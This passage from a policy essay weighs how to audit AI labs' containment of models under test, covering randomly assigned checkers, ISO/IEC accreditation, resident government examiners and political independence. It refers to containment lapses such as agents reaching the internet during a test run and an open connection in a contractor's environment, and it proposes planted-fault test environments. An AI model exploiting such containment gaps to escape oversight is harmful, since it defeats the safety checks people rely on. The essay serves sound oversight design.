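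Some auditors worked under both arrangements. They reported more honestly under the new one while still falsely passing plants under the old one, so a lack of skill can't explain the false reports. The old arrangement gave auditors an incentive to pass plants even if their fee didn't depend on the result, because a plant that disliked its readings could hire somebody else the following year. A lab that chose its own evaluator could do the same.

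The researchers changed several things at once, so their results don't isolate the effect of random assignment. The auditors' reports also went to a regulator that could close a plant. In a companion experiment, the same team arranged for government inspectors to visit plants more often, and pollution hardly fell, probably because the regulator mostly punished extreme cases. More visits to AI labs might achieve equally little if nobody acted on the findings.

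A containment scheme could borrow most of the design. Labs would pay into a fund, an agency would assign the checkers, and a second team would repeat some of the checks or search a random sample of logs. If the second team rechecked one report in five, a checker who falsified ten reports would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of having at least one rechecked. Finding enough checkers would be the hard part. A random draw among three or four testing firms would keep sending labs the same people, who might also hope to sell them other work.

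More auditors could be qualified to check containment than to measure dangerous capabilities. Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of a model from audits of the systems around it, such as access controls, logging and monitoring. They judge that ordinary IT and security auditors could do much of the work in systems audits, and that the findings from these audits stay valid for longer. Supporters of private verifiers argue, as in the Washington Examiner piece, that the government can't simply run the tests itself because they don't exist yet. That argument is fair for deciding whether a model is safe to release, but much weaker for containment.

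### What accreditation would take

Whoever assigns the checkers needs a way to tell which are competent. Laboratories are usually judged against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, sends assessors to watch the staff work and examine their records. The laboratory has to show that its methods are valid, that it knows how uncertain its results are, that its staff are competent and that commercial pressure doesn't affect its findings. It also has to compare its results with those of other laboratories where it can. Accreditation covers only the tests on a published list, so being accredited to test water for lead isn't evidence that a laboratory can test it for bacteria.

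Evaluators of dangerous capabilities would struggle to qualify. A water laboratory can practise on a sample with a known amount of lead, but nobody has a reference model with a known ability to break into a bank's computer systems. Two competent evaluators can also get very different scores from the same model if they give it different tools or budgets.

Containment checks would be easier to accredit. An accreditation body could commission a set of test environments with known faults, such as an open connection or an invented company with a real firm's name, and see how many each applicant found. It would need assessors who understood AI agents, and it could repeat the test every few months with new faults. Accreditation could cover a checker's competence with a type of environment, but the environment would still need a new inspection for each new model.

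ISO/IEC 17025 covers whether a laboratory's results are valid, and an earlier edition explicitly excluded safety requirements for running a laboratory. An accredited firm could therefore measure a model's hacking ability accurately while endangering people outside the test. ISO/IEC 17020, a companion standard for inspection bodies, is better suited to checking a containment boundary. ISO/IEC 17025 also requires laboratories to keep clients' information confidential unless the client agrees to disclosure or the law requires it. Accreditation would have given Irregular one more reason to stay silent about its other clients, so the duty to warn people has to come from a law or a contract.

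The US system for validating encryption products shows how these pieces can work together. NIST runs a programme that accredits private laboratories under ISO/IEC 17025 to test the products. The manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory, but a joint US and Canadian government programme reviews each report before it validates the product. Federal agencies may rely only on validated products to protect sensitive information, so manufacturers need validation to sell to them for that purpose. The government review offers some protection against the problem in Gujarat, but in recent years manufacturers have often waited more than a year for it. If a containment check took that long, developers would have tested several more models before it was finished.

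### Examiners inside the labs

Examiners who work inside a lab don't have to wait for a report. The SAFE AI Act and *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would both place government staff in the companies, and the framework would give them full access to facilities and models. Senator Adam Schiff, who sponsors the MONITOR Act, called truly independent monitors inside the companies one of the most promising suggestions (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026), though his bill relies on private verifiers. Hashim and colleagues report that the SI Force, a White House group, has also turned to private checkers, giving frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

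Resident examiners could respond to a containment failure while the test is still running. When OpenAI's staff let the June run continue, a resident examiner could have asked that day why the agents were on the internet, and one with the power to stop a test could have halted it. But an examiner at Anthropic might have missed the open connection in Irregular's environment, because the environment belonged to a contractor. A law would have to give examiners access wherever a lab's models are tested.

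Inspectors stationed on site can still miss a serious problem. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every American nuclear plant, yet in 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only an inner lining about three eighths of an inch thick was still holding back the pressure. The Government Accountability Office later found that inspectors had known of signs of leakage and corrosion but had not recognised how serious they were. AI examiners would face a less familiar technology that changes faster, and a government salary may not attract the people who understand it best.

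Labs could supply some of that understanding through internal auditors, who work for the company but report to its board. Gomez and colleagues note that in-house auditors can see sensitive technical material with less risk of a leak, while fully outsourced auditors raise fewer doubts about independence. Gomez and colleagues also found little evidence in 2025 that outside checks covered whether labs followed their own safety frameworks. An examiner would get more done by questioning the internal auditors and repeating some of their work than by starting from nothing.

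Government examiners also need independence from politicians. All three of the main bills would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which already houses the federal AI testing centre. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House has commercial and diplomatic reasons to want a model released quickly or held back. Examiners who answered to it might hesitate to stop a test it wanted finished, so a law that created them would have to protect them from being dismissed for stopping one.
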